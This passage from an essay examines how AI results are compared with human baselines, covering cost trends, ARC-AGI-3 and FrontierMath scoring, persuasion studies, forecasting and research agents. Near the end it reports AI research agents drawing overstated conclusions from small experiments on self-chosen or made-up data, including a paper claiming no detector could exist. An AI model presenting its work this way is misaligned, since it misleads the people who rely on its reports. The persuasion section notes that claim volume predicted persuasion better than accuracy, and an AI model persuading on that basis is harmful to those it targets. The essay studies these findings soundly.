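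Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a running list of solutions, shows that someone had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October. Many of the solutions came from a collection of over 700 proofs that OpenAI published that month. Epoch AI keeps outside solutions separate from its benchmark scores. The outside solutions show that more of the problems could be solved, but not how many Astra or any other model would solve in one attempt for $300.

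### Whether the cost objection expires

Objections to the cost of an AI result may weaken with time, because expensive results tend to get cheaper. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) tracked the cost of running models on tests of science, mathematics and software engineering between April 2024 and November 2025. The price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of about five to ten a year. The estimate for software engineering rests on only 13 data points, and its margin of error includes the possibility that the price did not fall.

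Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, finds a much slower decline. From January 2025 to July 2026, the price of a token from a model of constant capability fell by about 40% a year (95% interval: roughly 10% to 59%), or by a factor of about 1.7. There was no measurable fall from January to July 2026.

Gundlach and colleagues follow models that offered a better score or a lower price than any earlier model, whereas Zhu follows posted prices across the whole market and adjusts them for capability. Similarly, the price of the cheapest phone that can run a particular game may collapse while phones in general become better value more slowly.

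That explains only part of the gap. In Zhu's own data, the lowest listed price for more capable models fell by 37% to 57% a year, depending on how capable the models had to be, which is still far slower than a fivefold fall. The studies also cover different periods and use different standards of capability.

Neither rate applies directly to the cost of a whole task, because a model with cheap tokens may use more of them. In a September 2026 headline, Epoch AI reported that the price of AI was falling thirteenfold a year. Zhu traces a figure of that size to Emberson and Roodman, who estimated the cost of reaching a given level of performance by the cheapest route. Zhu couldn't confirm or refute it. Zhu's only data on how many tokens each model used per task came from a single measurement in the summer of 2026 by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, and covered 14 of the 87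 models behind the thirteenfold estimate. Zhu has withdrawn a result for the price per task that appeared in an earlier version of the paper.

The assumed rate of price decline makes a large difference. Suppose Astra's best run cost $171 per ARC-AGI-3 game, the lowest possible figure. If prices fell fivefold each year, Astra would match the $35 cost of a human success in about a year. At Zhu's rate, with the same number of tokens, it would take about three years. Zhu warns against using the figures for forecasts, so this example only illustrates how far apart the estimates are.

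Gundlach and colleagues found that running the best model available cost between three and 18 times more each year, even as older levels of performance became cheap. If the price of computation falls tenfold but a slightly better score takes a hundred times as much computation, the new record costs ten times as much as the old one did.

Some of the progress in AI scores came from bigger budgets. When Gundlach and colleagues held cost constant, scores on a benchmark of very hard science questions improved only about half as fast. The difference was much smaller in mathematics and software engineering.

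The philosopher Toby Ord had stressed that a company pays to train a model once but pays to run it every time someone uses it. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* replies that this burden may not last, because each level of capability soon becomes cheaper. That is a good answer to the complaint that a result is useless because nobody can afford it. But it applies to only one achievement at a time, so people can make the same complaint about the next record.

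Falling prices don't strengthen the claim that a system matched an Olympiad student under exam conditions. If the system needed a thousand attempts to find a proof, cutting the price of each attempt to a cent doesn't reduce that number.

### What each side brings to the test

Measuring time or energy only from the start of a test leaves out everything that happened beforehand. A person who read 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would read about 2.6 billion words in 60 years, while developers train large models on trillions. On the Erdős problems, Astra could also search an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers, which would take a person 1,300 years to read at one paper a day.

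People also inherit abilities. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* points out that nobody calls an individual pigeon intelligent for finding its way home, because evolution gave that ability to the species. The same is true of a person who learns to walk. The skill of recognising at a glance that a shape in a puzzle is a separate object probably also comes partly from evolution.

The essay also describes a "community of knowledge", the vast contributions by other people that support even simple parts of daily life. Written language made such communities global. A student who uses a theorem in an exam draws on centuries of work by people she has never met, and so does a model that learned the theorem from a textbook.

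There is no agreed way to compare a model's experience with a person's, partly because the two have no common unit. Measured in words, a model has far more experience than a person. But a small child also learns by watching, touching and dropping things, and nobody knows how many words of text equal an afternoon of playing with wooden blocks.

It is also unclear where to stop counting. If evolution counts toward the human total, some of it counts toward the machine's too, because the model learned from text written by people shaped by evolution and schools. Including the whole history would count much of it twice.

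The cost of training is also hard to divide among a model's uses. Suppose a company spends $100 million training a model that then answers a billion questions. Training adds ten cents to each answer if the cost is spread evenly, but it adds $100 million to a single Olympiad if the full cost is charged there. The student's schooling is no easier to divide, since she will use it for the rest of her life.

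Testers can at least limit practice on the tasks themselves. ARC Prize let its human testers see each game only once and gave them a single attempt. It also hid most of the games from AI developers, who could study only the 25 public ones. Unsolved problems offer stronger protection, because neither a person nor a model can have memorised a solution that doesn't exist, but that protection ends when someone publishes a solution. Epoch AI's remedy for later models is to leave out any problem whose solution appeared before their training data ended, and compare all the models on the rest.

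## Which humans set the standard

A tester who has matched the time, tools and money on both sides still has to choose the people and combine their results into a single figure. How she combines them can change who wins.

Suppose five people attempt four puzzles, each worth ten points. Ann, Ben and Cara are members of the public, while Dev and Eva are puzzle experts.

| | Puzzle 1 | Puzzle 2 | Puzzle 3 | Puzzle 4 | Total |
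|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 6 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| Ben | 0 | 2 | 0 | 6 | 8 |
| Cara | 2 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| Dev | 8 | 2 | 6 | 0 | 16 |
| Eva | 4 | 8 | 6 | 2 | 20 |

These results give five different human baselines:

| Baseline | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Average person | Mean of all five totals, out of 40 | 30% |
| Average expert | Mean of Dev's and Eva's totals | 45% |
| Best individual | Eva's total | 50% |
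| Best person on each puzzle | Highest mark on each puzzle, added up | 70% |
| At least someone in the panel | Puzzles on which anybody got five points or more | 100% |

An AI system that scored 60% would have twice the average person's score and would beat every individual on the panel. If the tester reported the panel's combined result as "the human score", the same system would be 40 points short of it.

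Nobody in the group could have scored 70% or 100% alone. Ben shares the lowest total, but he contributes to both figures because he solved the one puzzle that the experts failed to solve.

The size of the group matters too. If twenty more people from the same backgrounds took the test, the averages would probably stay about the same, but the other three figures could only stay the same or rise, as pass@k does with more attempts. The best individual may also have been lucky. If 100 people answer ten true-or-false questions by tossing coins, at least one will probably get nine or more right.

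### What "humans solve 100%" means

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), ARC Prize's paper on its puzzle games, states that humans can solve 100% of the games, while the best AI systems scored below 1% in March 2026. The human figure is a panel baseline, slightly stricter than the one in the invented example because at least two of the about ten people who tried each game had to finish every level.

ARC Prize included a game in its benchmark only if at least two people finished it. It tested 414 candidate games on 486 people, revised or left out those that fell short, and ended up with 135. Any set of games chosen this way would have a human score of 100%.

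Two successes out of ten is a lenient requirement. If each player independently had a one-in-five chance of finishing a game, at least two out of ten would finish it 62% of the time. With a one-in-ten chance, the game would still meet the requirement about a quarter of the time.

People finished only 42% of their attempts at the 25 public games, and ARC Prize's results vary a lot from game to game. All ten people who tried one game finished it, while only two of 14 finished another. One game, with 15 successes in 54 attempts, pulls the overall figure down, and weighting every game equally raises it to 45%. The 100% human score is therefore a kind of pass@k, in which each person counts as an attempt.

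The 42% may underestimate what people can do. Players earned a bonus for each game they finished, so they had a reason to abandon a hard one and try another. They had about 20 minutes per game, but half of the unsuccessful attempts lasted less than six minutes. However, ARC Prize excluded attempts of 30 actions or fewer and sessions in which people raced through the games with little effort, which probably made the human results look better.

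The 100% figure shows that people can finish these games without special training, so nobody can excuse an AI system's failure by calling the games impossible. But the figure doesn't measure how well a typical person plays.

### Ten actions against a hundred

The AI percentages measure something else. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology*, a system earns credit for a level by finishing it, and the amount depends on how many actions it took compared with a human player:

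level score = (human actions / AI actions)²

If the human needed 10 actions, a system that also needs 10 scores 100%, one that needs 20 scores 25%, and one that needs 100 scores 1%. Squaring the ratio of human to system actions penalises systems that try one thing after another until something works. Only moves in the game count as actions, so a system can think for as long as it likes without lowering its score.

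Later levels carry more weight. In a game with five levels, the first is worth one fifteenth of the score and the last is worth a third. A system that matches the human on the first four levels but never finishes the fifth gets 67%. A system that finishes the whole game but takes twice as many actions as the human on every level gets 25%.

The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* warned at the launch that people and machines were scored on different scales. The human score of 100% was the share of games that at least one person had finished, whereas the AI scores also depended on efficiency. Under the formula, a system that finished every game with ten times as many actions as the human baseline would score 1%. In practice it would score zero, because ARC Prize stops a system at five times the baseline to save money.

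But the scoring rule wasn't the only reason for the low AI scores. OpenAI says that in one of the public games, no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level by July 2026.

OpenAI also used the official recordings of human play to score people the same way as AI systems, and estimated that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. This is higher than the 42% of attempts that succeeded, probably because players get credit for the levels they finish before giving up. Even when it could retain its reasoning, GPT-5.6 Sol scored about ten points below the average tester. OpenAI benefits from a lower human figure, but ARC Prize has published the recordings, so anyone can check the estimate.

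### The second-best player and the median

The scoring formula requires a human action count for each level. ARC Prize at first used the count from the second-best of ten first-time players, excluding the fastest player to avoid basing the standard on an outlier. Critics objected that the second-best of ten does not represent ordinary people, although ARC Prize had presented the benchmark as easy for them.

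In April 2026 ARC Prize switched its baseline to the median player on each level, which it said would reduce the effect of luck. On at least one level, players had to choose early without knowing which option led to the shortest route, and the previous baseline was so tight that one unlucky guess could ruin a score. ARC Prize also raised the maximum score for a level from 100% to 115%, so that a very good result on one level could make up for a slightly weak result on another. Together, the changes raised scores by about half a percentage point.

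The median is still a demanding standard, because only players who finished the level count towards it. When the number of finishers is even, ARC Prize uses the slower of the two in the middle. So if two or three people finish a level, the "median" player is the second-best, as before. This happened on the final level, which counts most towards the score, in five of the 25 public games. In one of them, only three of 13 players reached the end.

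On the forum LessWrong, the user momom2 calls the comparison "basically p-hacking", meaning that ARC Prize adjusted its method until it got the result it wanted. One complaint is that people score 100% by definition, because they are the baseline. The p-hacking accusation seems too strong, since ARC Prize published its rule and much of its data. But the complaint is right that the 100% is not a measured average of human scores.

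ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra beat the median baseline on 96% of levels when it could keep its memory. *ARC-AGI-3* also describes a "best first-run playthrough", which adds up the fewest actions any tester needed on each level, even if they came from different people. This is the "best person on each puzzle" baseline. We can't infer from Astra's lead over the median how often it would beat this composite player or the best individual players.

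### ARC-AGI-2 and its human scores

An earlier ARC Prize benchmark caused a similar argument. ARC-AGI-2 consists of coloured grids in which the test-taker has to work out a rule from a few examples. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025), in *ARC-AGI-2*, report that at least two people solved every puzzle in the benchmark. They also give several lower figures, and a critic later added another:

| Human score | What it measures |
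|---|---|
| 100% | Puzzles that at least two people solved |
| 75% | Average success rate per puzzle |
| 66% | Success rate over all attempts |
| 62% | Success rate including puzzles left out of the benchmark |
| 53% or less | The critic's estimate for the puzzles used to score AI systems |

The critic read the last figure off a chart in the paper and suggested that easier practice puzzles had raised the 75% average. Whichever average is right, a model scoring 80% would have been above the average person but 20 points below the "human" score.

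The first ARC benchmark had yet another kind of human baseline. Two people attempted its hidden puzzles and scored 97% and 98%. ARC Prize made the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles harder. They took people 2.7 minutes on average, while people could solve many of the old ones almost at once. But the human baseline for ARC-AGI-2 is 100%, so comparing the scores could wrongly suggest that people found the new puzzles slightly easier.

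Chollet and colleagues interpreted pooled results differently for machines than for people. In a 2020 contest on the first benchmark, the best program solved 20% of the hidden puzzles, but 49% were solved by at least one team. The researchers took the 49% as a sign that brute-force search could solve nearly half the puzzles, which they considered a weakness of the benchmark, rather than as a score for AI. When they pooled people's results, they took the outcome as evidence that the puzzles suited human intelligence.

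This makes some sense, because they wanted puzzles that untrained people could solve and simple search programs could not. But no single contestant achieved either pooled score, so comparing either one with an individual contestant's score would be misleading.

The ARC-AGI-2 dispute matters less now that Google's Gemini Deep Think has scored about 85%, higher than all the human averages. The Decoder already described the benchmark as effectively saturated in March 2026.

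### Eight teams of mathematicians

Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* gives a clearer example of how much pooling can matter. In 2025 Epoch AI invited about 40 exceptional mathematics students and specialists to a contest at MIT. They formed eight teams of four or five and had four and a half hours to solve 23 problems. They could use the internet and write code, but could not use generative AI or ask anyone outside their team for help.

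The average team solved 19% of the problems. OpenAI's o4-mini, at medium reasoning effort, solved five problems (22%), beating the average team by less than one problem. But the teams combined solved eight (35%), counting every problem that at least one team solved.

Epoch AI considered the combined score because the harder problems came from four fields and no team had a specialist in all of them. The average therefore probably understated what a well-chosen team could do. But the combined score gave people eight tries at each problem, while the model had one. Epoch AI describes this as something like pass@8 and suggests that a reasonable human baseline lay between 20% and 30%.

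Even the average came from teams, not individuals. The combined score took about 180 hours of human work, if everyone worked for the whole contest. The model took 5 to 20 minutes per problem, or less than eight hours in total.

Epoch AI then tried to estimate how the teams would have done on the full benchmark, which had a different mix of easy and hard problems. Its adjustment raised the average to about 30% and the combined score to 52%. But the same adjustment predicted that o4-mini would score about 37%, when it had scored 19%, so Epoch AI was unsure whether the method was reliable.

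It would be fairer to compare the combined human teams with combined AI runs. In a later analysis, Epoch AI counted every FrontierMath problem solved by any of the runs it had collected, a measure it called "pass@the-kitchen-sink", and got 165 of 290 (57%). But even this comparison was unequal, because it included 127 runs by various models and only eight human teams.

Newer models have surpassed both human scores. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems from FrontierMath's fourth and hardest tier, which was not part of the contest.

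### Scales for the whole of humanity

Many human baselines are weaker than these. Romero and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Wei and colleagues, which found that researchers often tested only a few people or recruited whoever was convenient. Some gave people and models different sets of questions, and some didn't report how uncertain their results were.

Even a careful comparison can be very uncertain. If the 23 contest problems are a random sample of similar ones, o4-mini's five solutions are compatible with a true success rate from about 10% to 42%. That range includes both the average team's score and the combined score.

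Better reporting would help. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, the standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, asks developers to state how many people took part, their qualifications and how they were recruited. It also asks for a reason if the human figure is neither an average nor the same measure as the model's. A similar rule for puzzle games would have required ARC Prize to explain why it put a panel's 100% beside the models' efficiency scores.

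Romero and colleagues propose a more ambitious remedy. They want to replace "human level" on a particular benchmark with scales that show what share of the world's population could do something. Their method has four steps:

1. Collect questions from tests that many people have taken, such as the PISA and TIMSS school tests, along with the share who answered each one correctly.
2. Have a language model rate how much each question demands of 18 kinds of ability and knowledge.
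3. Have a language model estimate what share of all living people would answer correctly. It takes into account who originally sat the test, and allows for age, access to schooling, health and how much people forget after they leave school.
4. Convert that share, p, into a difficulty level with the formula L = −log_B(p).

If the base B is 10, a tenth as many people would succeed at each level as at the level below. A question that one person in ten could answer is at level 1, and a question that one person in a thousand could answer is at level 3. Romero and colleagues estimate B separately for each ability so that levels are comparable across abilities. They liken their scales to horsepower, which lets us describe a mill and a light bulb in the same unit.

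Such a scale would remain meaningful after models had saturated a benchmark, because the next, harder benchmark could use the same levels. It could also show where a model is strong. In the first results, current AI systems compared better with people on knowledge than on the other abilities.

The third step is the weak point, because nobody has tested a representative sample of humanity. Romero and colleagues checked their method by giving a language model a subgroup's results and asking it to predict the results of everyone who took the test. The best version made only small errors. But predicting how other pupils did on a school test is easier than predicting how a retired farmer on another continent would do on it.

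A world scale also isn't the right standard for every purpose. A patient considering a surgical robot would want to know how it compares with surgeons. Knowing that it operates better than 99% of humanity would not reassure her, since nearly everyone would be very bad at surgery.

### Debate champions and canvassers

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with people who had shown that they were good at persuasion, as well as with ordinary people. In their main experiments, participants rated how far they agreed with one of ten British policy proposals, had a typed conversation with a person or an AI system, and then rated it again. The participants weren't told which they were talking to. The table gives each group's effect in percentage points, compared with a chat about something non-political:

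| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Selected laypeople | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

AI's lead over random laypeople was nearly twice as large as its lead over the debaters. But unlike in the FrontierMath contest, the choice of humans did not change who won.

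The selected laypeople were roughly the top tenth of 1,154 people in a four-round tournament. Hackenburg and colleagues chose them based on their tournament conversations, then compared them with AI in new ones. This deals well with lucky winners, because someone who did well by chance in the tournament would have no particular reason to be lucky again.

The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four of them were world champions. They voted on which proposals everyone in the main experiment would argue for, and spent about eight hours on paid research. They could win prizes of up to £1,000 and earned a bonus based on how well they did relative to AI. These conditions make it hard to argue that they were unprepared or didn't care about the result.

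Forty-three of the debaters returned for two four-hour coaching sessions. They could practise against the AI system, see how much each of their earlier conversations had changed someone's mind, and read what the system would have written in their place. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made about 54% more factual claims. Their persuasive effect rose by one percentage point, too little to rule out chance, and they remained 4.1 points behind AI in the same experiment.

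Hackenburg and colleagues also found no sign that any individual could beat AI. They made 318 estimates of persuasiveness for 275 people, counting returning debaters twice. After adjusting for luck, the highest estimate was still four points below AI. Without the adjustment, three estimates were significantly above AI, but chance alone would have produced about 16 if everyone had been as persuasive as AI.

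Hackenburg and colleagues closed the gap most successfully by limiting the AI systems to roughly human speed and length. The debaters' messages averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half to write, while the AI systems wrote 294 words in under a second. Under the limits, the systems did exactly as well as the coached debaters, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points either way.

The AI's advantage over champion debaters seems to come from the amount of information it can deliver, so the study doesn't show that it argues better word for word. The systems made about 37 factual claims per conversation without the limits and about 12 when slowed down. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. A political campaign that wanted to change minds by text would still have no reason to slow its system down.

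In the last experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for the same charity. They increased donations by 6.6 pence per person, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 increased them by 21.3 pence. The claim that AI was "more than 3x more effective" comes from this result. The exact multiple is uncertain, because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly have been between 1.5 and 11.6 pence, but AI's lead of about 15 pence is well supported.

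Choosing proven experts deals with the complaint that AI has only beaten whoever was easy to recruit, but it doesn't settle what they should be expert in. The professional canvassers had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers, yet they were no better at changing political opinions by text than the winners of an online tournament. Experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians might do better, and so might people who can speak to their audience face to face. The persuaders were also strangers to the people they were trying to convince. A doctor writing to her own patient, or a trusted friend, may have an advantage over a debating champion.

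The effects also faded. Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants in the political experiments five to ten months later. Among those who replied, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. In the charity experiment, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on new donations about four and a half months later.

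The human persuaders also had to work alone and write every message during the conversation. The researchers had disabled copying and pasting to keep out AI-written text, which also stopped the persuaders from pasting in text they had prepared themselves. A real campaign could give its staff a library of researched answers to paste in, which might bring them much closer to the machine's speed.

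## Institutions as the standard

If a political campaign hired the debating champions who lost to AI systems, it would give them researchers and a manager to review the results. In many fields, the best human work comes from groups organised this way.

Singer and Garzino Demo argue that a group can reach solutions that none of its members would have found alone. Their example is the discovery of DNA's structure, which depended on Rosalind Franklin's X-ray images and on the theoretical tools that James Watson and Francis Crick combined with them. An organised group also has tools, records and review. An engineer at a bridge-building firm uses software that other people wrote, looks up the firm's earlier bridges and has a colleague check her calculations. A highway authority that wanted to replace the firm with an AI system would learn little from testing the system against that engineer without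 her software, records and colleagues.

Riehl objected that AI systems had entered an event for individuals as teams. That objection disappears if the human side is a team too, and critics can object only that the AI's team is far larger. But the AI company also gives up the advantage of competing against a single person. A system that outscores one Olympiad medallist might lose to six medallists with a library and a week to work.

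### How many people, and for how long

In *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023), the AI researcher Richard Ngo measures the size of the human opponent by time. He calls a system a "t-AGI" if it beats most human experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts have time t. A one-second AGI has to recognise objects in pictures and answer trivia questions. A one-hour AGI has to sit exams, diagnose patients and write short articles, and a one-month AGI has to supervise large projects or write a new operating system.

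Ngo added a second number, n, to describe superhuman systems. A (t, n)-AGI beats any group of n people who work together on a task for time t. He typically thinks of superintelligence as a (1 year, 8 billion)-AGI, which would outdo all of humanity working together for a year.

If t = 1 hour and n = 1, the system has to beat any single person who has an hour for the task. If t = 1 month and n = 50, it has to beat any fifty people who have a month, including fifty experienced programmers who have worked together for years. At 160 working hours a month each, the human side then puts in 8,000 hours of work instead of one.

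Multiplying the number of people by the hours each person works would lose information. Eight thousand people with one hour each also put in 8,000 hours, but they could not write an operating system, because an hour is too short for them to agree on who should do what. They would, however, be very good at checking 80,000 pages for spelling mistakes.

Adding the second number makes the definition stricter, because a one-hour AGI only has to beat most experts, while a (1 hour, 1)-AGI has to beat every individual, including the best one alive at each task.

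Ngo limits the humans' time but not the number of AI copies or how long they run, because he expects that a system able to do a task at all will nearly always need only a negligible share of the world's computing power. A commenter objected that it would be cheating to ask a question and hold only the human to one second. Ngo replied that this was the whole point of his framework, which compares what AIs can do in any amount of time with what people can do in a limited time.

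That is a reasonable way to describe what a system can achieve, as long as nobody mistakes it for a contest under equal conditions. A negligible share of the world's computing power can still cost more than a customer can afford. Epoch AI spent $220,000 on the Erdős problems, which is negligible on a world scale, but few mathematics departments could spend that much on five proofs.

A single value of t can also hide large differences between tasks. The same reader pointed out that summarising a 10,000-page book and designing a new kind of laser sensor might both take a person a month, but expected AI to manage the summary far sooner. Ngo agreed that AI would not become capable of all one-month tasks at the same time. The notation works better for one task at a time. By Sumner's estimate, the human standard for translating Bun would be three engineers for a year, or (1 year, 3).

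Neither number includes an institution's equipment or records. Fifty meteorologists with a supercomputer and decades of measurements are a much stronger opponent than fifty without them.

### Weather forecasts

Developers of AI weather models usually compare them with the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which has the support of 35 countries and has issued forecasts since 1979. It is hard to say what t should be for ECMWF, because its supercomputer produces a forecast within hours but the physics-based model it runs took nearly fifty years to develop.

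Google DeepMind's GraphCast, which the company described in Science in 2023, learned to forecast from 39 years of past weather. It uses the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago to predict the state six hours from now, then feeds each prediction back in until it reaches ten days. Google DeepMind compared it with ECMWF's main forecast on 1,380 combinations of variable, altitude and time ahead, and GraphCast had the smaller error on 90% of them. A later model, GenCast, produces a set of possible forecasts up to 15 days ahead. In Nature in December 2024, the company reported that GenCast beat ECMWF's own set of forecasts on 97% of 1,320 such combinations.

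In February 2025 ECMWF began running its own AI model alongside its physics-based one. It reported that the AI model was up to 20% more accurate on some measures and used about a thousandth of the energy to make a forecast. In July it added a version that produces many forecasts. When Google announced WeatherNext 2 that November, its main comparison was with its own previous AI model.

Hardly anyone calls it cheating to compare GenCast with ECMWF's physics-based model, although GenCast makes dozens of attempts at each forecast. ECMWF does the same, running its model about fifty times from slightly different starting points. Both are also machines built by large groups of people, so nobody expects the comparison to show who is cleverer. Google DeepMind tested GraphCast and GenCast on past weather from years it had kept out of their training data, so the models couldn't have memorised the answers.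 And a farmer who wants to know whether it will rain on Thursday doesn't mind how the forecast is made.

A more serious complaint is that the AI models depend on the institution they beat. GraphCast learned from records that ECMWF had compiled, and it needs an estimate of today's weather to start from, which ECMWF produces by combining millions of observations. Learning from ECMWF's records isn't cheating, but if ECMWF closed, it would produce no more records or estimates for the AI models to use. The scores show that AI can turn ECMWF's estimate of today's weather into a better forecast than ECMWF's own physics-based model can, but not that AI could replace ECMWF.

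Scoring on error alone can also reward a forecast that can't come true. Suppose a storm will drop 20 millimetres of rain on one of two towns and miss the other, and each town is equally likely to be hit. A forecaster who picks one town is exactly right half the time and wrong by 20 millimetres in both towns the other half. The usual measure averages the squared errors, so she scores half of 20², or 200. A forecaster who predicts 10 millimetres for each town is always wrong by 10 in both, and gets a better score of 10², or 100.

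GraphCast's developers trained it to minimize squared error, so its forecasts blur at longer ranges. GenCast avoids much of this blurring by producing many sharp forecasts, some with a storm over one town and some with it over another. Neither model is limited to ECMWF's accuracy, but Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* notes that weather forecasts become random about 15 days ahead because the atmosphere is chaotic.

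### World events

Forecasters of elections, wars and oil prices give probabilities, and a common way to mark them also uses squared errors. If p is the probability that someone gave and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, the Brier score is

(p − y)²

Lower scores are better, and a person who always says 50% scores 0.25. Suppose three people give an event chances of 90%, 60% and 30%, and it happens. Their scores are 0.01, 0.16 and 0.49, which average 0.22. The average of their forecasts is 60%, which scores 0.16. Under this rule, the average forecast never scores worse than the members' scores do on average, so a crowd has an advantage over a single forecaster even if its members never talk to each other.

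Published comparisons have matched individuals and groups in several ways:

| Comparison | AI side | Human side | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament, October 2023 to January 2024 | Median of 12 models | Median of a crowd of 925 people | No significant difference |
| Metaculus, four quarters to mid-2025 | Team of the best bots | Team of professional forecasters | People ahead each time |
| ForecastBench, October 2025 | GPT-4.5 alone | Median of superforecasters | People ahead |
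| ForecastBench, July 2026 | System that combines several models | Median of superforecasters | No significant difference |
| Metaculus Cup, summer 2026 | Individual bots | Hundreds of individual entrants | Bots first, second and fifth |

The first comparison comes from *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues, 2024), which asked twelve models each question three times, within 48 hours of its opening, so no model could have read the outcome. Together, the models significantly beat a forecaster who always answers 50%, which GPT-4 alone had not done in an earlier test. Their accuracy was not statistically different from the human crowd's, but with only 31 questions, the study could have missed a real difference. In a second experiment, GPT-4 and Claude 2 improved by 17% to 28% when they saw the human crowd's median, but averaging the human and machine forecasts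 worked better.

ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news, collects forecasts from several models and has another model study their reasoning before producing a final forecast.

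Critics have called the superforecaster baseline both too strong and too weak. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's earlier announcement, *How well can large language models predict the future?*, thought it unfair to compare one model with the median of a crowd. This is Riehl's complaint with the sides reversed, and the arithmetic above supports it. The complaint doesn't apply to Cassi's system, which is also a group.

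Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) objects that the superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, largely alone and with little updating. They normally discuss questions and revise their answers, and experiments have found that teams do better than individuals. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the result, but its objection is sound. Taking the median of separate people's forecasts is the human equivalent of majority voting, whereas an institution is closer to a swarm. The Forecasting Research Institute itself warns that extrapolating from 2024 becomes less reliable over time, and it plans a new round with superforecasters this autumn.

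AI systems may also be benefiting from another institution, the prediction market. Half of ForecastBench's questions come from prediction markets and similar platforms, and the AI systems can see the current price, which sums up what many people believe. Good Judgment points out that one model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) checked all 527 forecasters that ForecastBench had tested by 11 August. Of those with enough finished questions to judge, 442 did worse than the price. After allowing for the number of tests, none did reliably better, and the two that came closest were Cassi's system and the superforecaster median. Matching the superforecasters on these questions may therefore require little more than following the market price.

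Groups of models do less well without such help. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) collected probabilities from 15 models, without search, on 254 questions from the platform Manifold Markets. A formula with learned weights for each model beat every individual model. But the market was substantially more accurate than the models, even using its price on the date each model's training data ended, so later news doesn't fully explain its advantage.

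The forecasting platform Metaculus has run the comparisons with the fairest format, matching a team of its best human forecasters against a team of the best bots on the same live questions. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) reports that the humans won in all four quarters from mid-2024 to mid-2025, although chance could explain one of the wins. These results are more than a year old and the bots have since improved, but no newer contest between two teams has been run as carefully.

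The Metaculus Cup, which an AI won for the first time on 5 September 2026, is mainly a contest between individuals. The winning bot's developer, Jeffrey Liang, says he spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. His bot also beat four start-ups that had raised over $15 million between them, so money doesn't explain his success. Entrants earned the most points by staying close to the right answer for longest, which favours software that can check the news at any hour. Hindustan Times cautions that the human entrants are not necessarily the world's best, and that people now use AI for their own research.

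Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with one of the start-ups, says such results are closer to exhibition matches than to strict head-to-head contests. He also says that AI can do in half an hour the research and analysis that would take him a week. For that part of the job, the human standard would be (1 week, 1). A forecast from human superforecasters can cost over $10,000 and take a week, while one company's AI produces one in ten minutes for a few dollars. A ministry with a hundred questions and a small budget might sensibly choose the AI even if a team of people were slightly more accurate.

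### Research

Forecasts of weather and elections can eventually be checked against what happened. Research usually can't be checked this way, so scientists rely on one another's judgement. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used that judgement as the test in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers that human teams had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The researchers who wrote the papers then marked the agents' results as they would a conference submission.

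One question was about the structure of the personas, or characters, that a language model can adopt, and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when tabular data no longer resemble the data a model was trained on. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 for running the model, separate credits for experiments, and access to the open internet. Much like a small research group with its own referees, it could send out subagents and request reviews from another copy of the model and three outside AI reviewing tools.

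The agents did the engineering almost without help. They surveyed the literature, repaired faulty computers and ran hundreds of experiments. The only technical obstacle they could not overcome was a bug in the harness, which the researchers fixed. Nine of the eleven collaborators who made predictions beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors.

But the authors clearly rejected both papers, giving them 2 and 1 out of 6. They found the agents' first ideas reasonable and similar to their own early approaches. The agents then abandoned those ideas after small experiments on data they had picked or made up themselves. In the second project, the agent considered six approaches and gave up on all of them within 14 hours, with 110 hours left. It then wrote a paper concluding that no such detector could exist. One author called this "a huge leap" from a few failed attempts.

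For a comparison with institutions, the agents' most interesting failure was how they responded to review. Their own reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the same faults that the human experts found later. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. In a good laboratory, a senior colleague who read ten such reviews would have told the team to start again, but the agents had no one in that role. They had not run out of resources, since both had spent less than half of the $3,000.

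In a second test, GPT-5.6 Sol worked on the table question in OpenAI's own harness. It had many of the same problems, although it spent all its money in just over two days. This makes it less likely that the first harness caused the problems.

In Ngo's terms, the human standard was several months of work by seven authors in one case and four in the other. The human teams also used far more computing power for their experiments. But each agent had to answer only one question from the original paper, and the reviewers objected to the choice of experiments, not their number.

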